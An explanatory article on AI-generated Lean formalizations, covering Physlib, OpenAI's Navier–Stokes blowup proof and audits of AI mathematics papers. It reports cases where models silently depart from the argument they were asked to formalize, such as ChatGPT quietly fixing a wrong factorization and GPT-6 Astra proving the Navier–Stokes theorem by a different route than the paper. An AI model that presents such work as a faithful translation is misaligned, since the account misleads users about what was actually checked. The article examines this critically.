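According to Douglas, the typical error in an AI-written derivation is an invented assumption presented as if it followed from earlier steps. In a Lean theorem, such an assumption has to appear somewhere. Douglas recommends `#print axioms` to find what a result depends on, but it lists only the mathematical axioms. The physical hypotheses are in the theorem's statement, where a physicist has to read them and decide whether to believe them.

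### Physlib and the pull of speed

Anyone who uses a Lean theorem about physics has to trust the definitions in its statement. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that physicists should keep such definitions in a shared library that people review. They want Physlib, formed in March 2026 when PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo merged, to be that library. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *PhysLean moving again*, explained that the merger was meant to prevent fragmentation. Another user pointed out that the scientific Python libraries scipy and scikit-learn are separate.

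Physlib contributors start wherever a physicist would, as Tooby-Smith did with the formula for the Higgs potential, rather than deriving all of physics from one set of axioms. Someone can later derive those starting points from a deeper theory. Maintainers review each contribution to the main library. A separate section, PhyslibAlpha, has lower standards for contributions, and according to the project's page on Reservoir, the maintainers don't promise to repair its contents when they break.

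The case for review rests on the view of Krippendorf and colleagues that AI is better at writing proofs, which Lean can check, than at choosing definitions. They say trust in a definition can come from authority, meaning that someone other than the author has reviewed it, or from reuse, which the AxQM team also cites in support of its definitions. AI can strengthen the trust that comes from reuse by writing many lemmas that would fail if a definition were wrong.

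Krippendorf and colleagues use the term "AI-blitz" for fast formalization projects in which someone asks a general model to produce as much Lean as possible and looks at the result afterwards. One such effort produced 130,000 lines of topology in two weeks. Hardly anyone reads the definitions in these repositories, so users can't trust them on the authority of human reviewers. A second AI model can review the definitions, but then people have to trust that model.

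Krippendorf and colleagues think this work can still provide training data and benchmarks, show what is possible, and help a researcher make quick progress on a single project. One line of a derivation could once take a day to write in Lean. Now that the process is faster, it is worthwhile to formalize even a calculation in classical mechanics that people may never need again.

The missing review matters more for a library whose definitions other people will build on than for a single result such as the QAOA conjecture, where a reader has only one statement to check.

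Tooby-Smith started the project that became PhysLean, so the case for Physlib comes partly from someone with a stake in it. Krippendorf and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge its main weakness, a shortage of reviewers. AI saves contributors time, but maintainers still have to read what they submit. Maintainers also get less recognition than before, because researchers used to earn credit mainly by formalizing new results, which AI has made easier. Mathlib has long had a backlog of contributions and now has an organization that pays people to help review them, but Physlib has no equivalent.

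## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and what Lean checked

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to describe moving fluids, can break down. One AI system found the argument, and another model wrote a proof in Lean. A month later, three mathematicians objected that the Lean proof differs from the 166-page written one, though they did not dispute the theorem.

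### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The equations are Newton's second law for a fluid of constant density:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The second equation rules out compression.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time t = 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded. A smooth force has derivatives of every order, so it never jumps or becomes infinite.

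Anyone can choose a flow, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force f. The difficulty is keeping f smooth while the velocity becomes infinite. The function x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, is a simpler example. For it to satisfy x′ = −x + f, the force has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. But it satisfies x′ = x² + f with no force, because x′ and x² are both 1/(1 − t)². The Navier–Stokes equations contain a similar squared term, (u · ∇)u, and OpenAI's flow uses it to cancel the parts that become infinite.

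The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes ever thinner. If τ is the time left before the blowup and h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height like τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared:

τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

So when the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the speed grows about a hundredfold, but the core's energy falls to roughly a hundredth. This vortex alone would still need an infinite force at the edge of the core. The proof adds rings of oscillating pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

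The theorem is about the equations, which assume constant density, rather than real water. Water compresses noticeably as its speed approaches that of sound in water, about 1,500 meters per second, so the assumption fails well before the speed becomes infinite.

### What the Lean theorem states

The description of the Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* states the result differently. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. A second theorem covers fluids whose motion repeats in space. Neither theorem's description mentions a vortex or a fluid starting from rest. According to *Singular Forces on the Whole Space* (2026), the constructed flow is in a separate declaration, `selected_compact_candidate`, and another declaration states that the flow starts from rest.

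The Lean wording follows the Clay Mathematics Institute's official Millennium Prize problem, which offers four statements to prove. Statement A is that smooth solutions always exist in unlimited space when there is no outside force, and statement B is the same claim for the periodic case. OpenAI proved statements C and D, which are that no such solution exists for some initial data and some smooth force.

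*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that by "the Navier–Stokes problem" most people mean the version without a force. OpenAI's theorem doesn't settle that version, because an unforced fluid flow may still remain smooth. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), written after the announcement, sets out criteria for finding an unforced blowup.

To prove C, the proof has to construct a flow that blows up and show that any other smooth solution with the same start, the same force and bounded energy agrees with OpenAI's flow until the blowup. Otherwise, a different solution might continue smoothly past t = 1.

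Anyone comparing the Lean statement with the official one has to watch for Lean's default values. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate Lean version of the problem, computes ∇ · u as 0 wherever u has no derivative. A velocity field with a jump would therefore pass the incompressibility test at the jump, unless u is also required to be smooth.

### From a rumor to a Lean proof in five days

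OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents, running on an internal model still in training, to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B, and others C or D. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

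The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI did not give a dollar cost, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an outside guess of nearly $1 million for computing. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

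Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the Lean version. The estimate starts from an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. Cook calls the reduction to 17 hours a saving of four orders of magnitude. This is a clear gain in speed, but 17 hours is elapsed time, so any saving in effort depends on how many agents took part. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 17 hours, they would have spent 170,000 agent-hours, more than Cook's estimate for people.

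The rumor concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had proved a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, checked it in Lean, and posted it the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that they had that result first. It denies having seen their work before they published it, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

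Buckmaster held back a further result, on Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because its Lean check was unfinished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp to claim a theorem before they have explained it properly. This practice gives them a reason to publish a Lean proof and a written proof that don't yet match.

### Two places where the proofs differ

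Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise the objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They distinguish proving a given theorem in Lean, with a written proof as a guide, from translating the written proof itself. A model that uses the written proof only as a guide can depart from it whenever that helps the code compile.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the claim, but the user's argument was still wrong.

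Their first example from the Navier–Stokes proof is Lemma 8.6. It concerns an operator N that measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. The proof has to undo N. If the function is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂, this means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. That number can be small. For k₁ = 12 and k₂ = −5 it is about −0.03, so the division greatly magnifies the wave. To control the result, the proof uses extra derivatives of the original function F:

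Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The Lean bound needs one more derivative, so it is weaker. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, and the Lean proof sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's bound looks correct too. F has derivatives of every order, and the finished Lean proof shows that the weaker bound is enough.

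The second example comes from the uniqueness argument, which shows that the difference w between two solutions is zero. To do this, the argument bounds the pressure's contribution at the edge of a region of radius about R. B measures the size of w in the region, and A measures how sharply w varies there.

Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

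The paper and the Lean proof differ in their methods as well as their formulas. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof combines a more elementary property of those operators with an inequality about derivatives, which introduces A.

Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare, but both seem to work in the argument. By a standard inequality, B is at most a constant times A + 1/R, so both bounds are at most a constant times (1 + A^(3/2))/R. Viscosity contributes an opposing term of size A², and what remains tends to zero as R grows.

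The examples therefore show that GPT-6 Astra did not translate the paper line by line. They don't reveal an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra which two passages they suspected, and it took about three minutes to describe the differences in each. They also checked both proofs by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They expect to find more differences, including in the Euler proof.

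OpenAI describes the repository as a formalization of the paper's results, a description that also fits a different proof of the same theorem. The kernel's check establishes that the theorem in the Lean file is true, apart from the remote chance of a bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But the check doesn't establish that the paper's 166 pages are a correct proof. Only people reading them, or a much closer translation into Lean, can determine that. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse part of the argument. For example, a researcher who cites Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives can't rely on the Lean proof of a bound with five.

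A project can follow a written source more closely. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a paper on quantum complexity theory, language models wrote all the Lean code, but people resolved discrepancies with the original paper as they arose. One of the original paper's authors then helped check the main statement and every definition it depends on.

### Why no program can translate everything

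Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about translation that doesn't depend on the Navier–Stokes examples. Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This trivial-looking remark makes sense only if n exists.

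For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the minimum doesn't exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A Lean version can still compile because Mathlib defines the minimum of an empty set as 0, as in the branch-number proof, so r becomes 1 and the equation holds. A faithful translator would have to notice the problem and refuse to translate the statement.

With nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether n exists. Checking even one value of n can require an endless search for solutions, and there are infinitely many values to check. Bastounis and colleagues show that the task is impossible even for a program that could solve the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop). Other texts contain hidden questions that are even harder, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

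This rules out a translator that handles every text correctly. It doesn't make any particular paper impossible to translate, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent programmers from proving that a particular program stops. A translator can also write "n exists" as a hypothesis, which adds something the author left unsaid but makes the doubtful assumption visible to readers. Neither Navier–Stokes mismatch involved an undecidable question; the model took a different route to the theorem, and the compiler accepted it.

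More ordinary failures are better evidence about current systems. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Meta reported success with 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single statement there without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly using other AI systems.

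### The 722 papers

OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers on October 6, 2026. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, says that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, though his count of 290 would make it 40%. OpenAI never said that the code states every paper's main theorem. In the 38 or so cases where it doesn't, Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the Lean work was complete. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Instead of the conjecture, the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is still an impressive result.

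By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But three retractions in five weeks, out of more than 400 papers without code, can't establish how reliable the others are. They also don't establish that the papers with code are right. For many of those, nobody had yet worked through Buzzard's four questions, though he had no particular reason to expect failures.

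Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the article "Proofs and Prompts", believes results that Lean has checked but calls that belief an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying and failing to refute it, which sharpens their intuition, and that a certificate doesn't give them that experience.

### A human audit of ten earlier proofs

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the most detailed human review of OpenAI's mathematics. It examines ten results that the company announced on August 1, but not the Navier–Stokes proof or the 722 papers. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten results used about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model formalized each result in Lean.

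Sienicki and Sienicki draw on 18 assessments, at least one for each result, from a project they took part in. None reports a confirmed error in a main theorem. But the reviewers did not rebuild every proof, and some accepted long calculations without rederiving them.

Their most serious doubt concerns the eighth result, an inequality about volumes known as Ehrhart's conjecture. One reviewer found several steps too compressed to check and asked for a major revision. The Lean code for this result has no `sorry`, so the formal proof can be complete even though specialists can't follow the written one.

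The reviewers had mistakenly reported an error in the sixth result, which is about quantum games played many times in parallel. The formula concerned the probability of losing a round, which the paper marked with a bar over a letter. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula seemed to be about the probability of winning. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

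Later research supports some of the results. OpenAI had used an infinite family of counterexamples to disprove Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Zhou, working independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a pair. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but not that OpenAI's whole family is correct.

### Short statements with long definitions

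A person who trusts the kernel needs to read very little of this code. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that statements and definitions make up 0.263% of the Lean code in the repository for the ten August results. For Connes's conjecture, they take up 223 lines. But deciding whether those lines express what Connes meant requires a specialist in the field who also reads Lean, and may take several days.

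Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom Math's Lean statement of the theorem takes up five lines, but the file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI that *Prove2Me* (2026) describes as an extension of Mathlib's foundations. About 5,600 lines determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks.

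Buzzard counts the existence of a proof as the best evidence for these definitions, and it is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. A definition that is too broad is harder to detect. If one of the families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial. A definition of "simple" that wrongly excluded some groups would also make the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the definitions or test them with further theorems.

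The problem also arises before a proof is finished. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Other researchers are writing statements before anyone tries to prove them in Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers main theorems from a leading journal and leaves each proof as `sorry`. An AI model compares every statement with the original paper and is told to look for errors, not to attempt the proof.
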